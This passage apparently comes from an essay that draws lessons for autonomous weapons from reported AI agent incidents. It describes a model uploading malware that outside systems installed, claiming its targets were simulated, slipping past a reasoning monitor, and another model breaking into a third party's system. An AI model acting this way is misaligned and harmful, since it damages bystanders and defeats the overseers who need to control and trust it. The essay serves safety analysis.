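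This model was still trying to complete its assigned task. Nobody had told it to stop, and its instructions were wrong about where it was. A weapon's agent could make a similar mistake if its developers had trained it mainly in simulators and on test ranges. It might treat a real street as part of an exercise and the people there as dummies. Authenticating orders would not prevent this, because every order would be genuine.

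Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic had first suggested that its models sincerely believed they were attacking simulated targets. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

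An agent's account of its situation is therefore a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Direct statements worked better than clues. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live computer on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original upload, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. If agents on weapons behave similarly, a limit given at launch may have less effect than one repeated just before an attack. Armies can avoid relying on the agent's judgment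 by using dummy warheads in every exercise and keeping live ones locked until an operator confirms that the mission is real.

An agent may also need a way to stop itself. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it couldn't finish, and tried to abort the task, but another configuration error prevented the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for the target and broke into a third party's system. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the unreleased research model a working command for ending an impossible task, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A munition that can't find its launcher should have a similar option, so that it doesn't have to keep searching until it finds something that resembles one.
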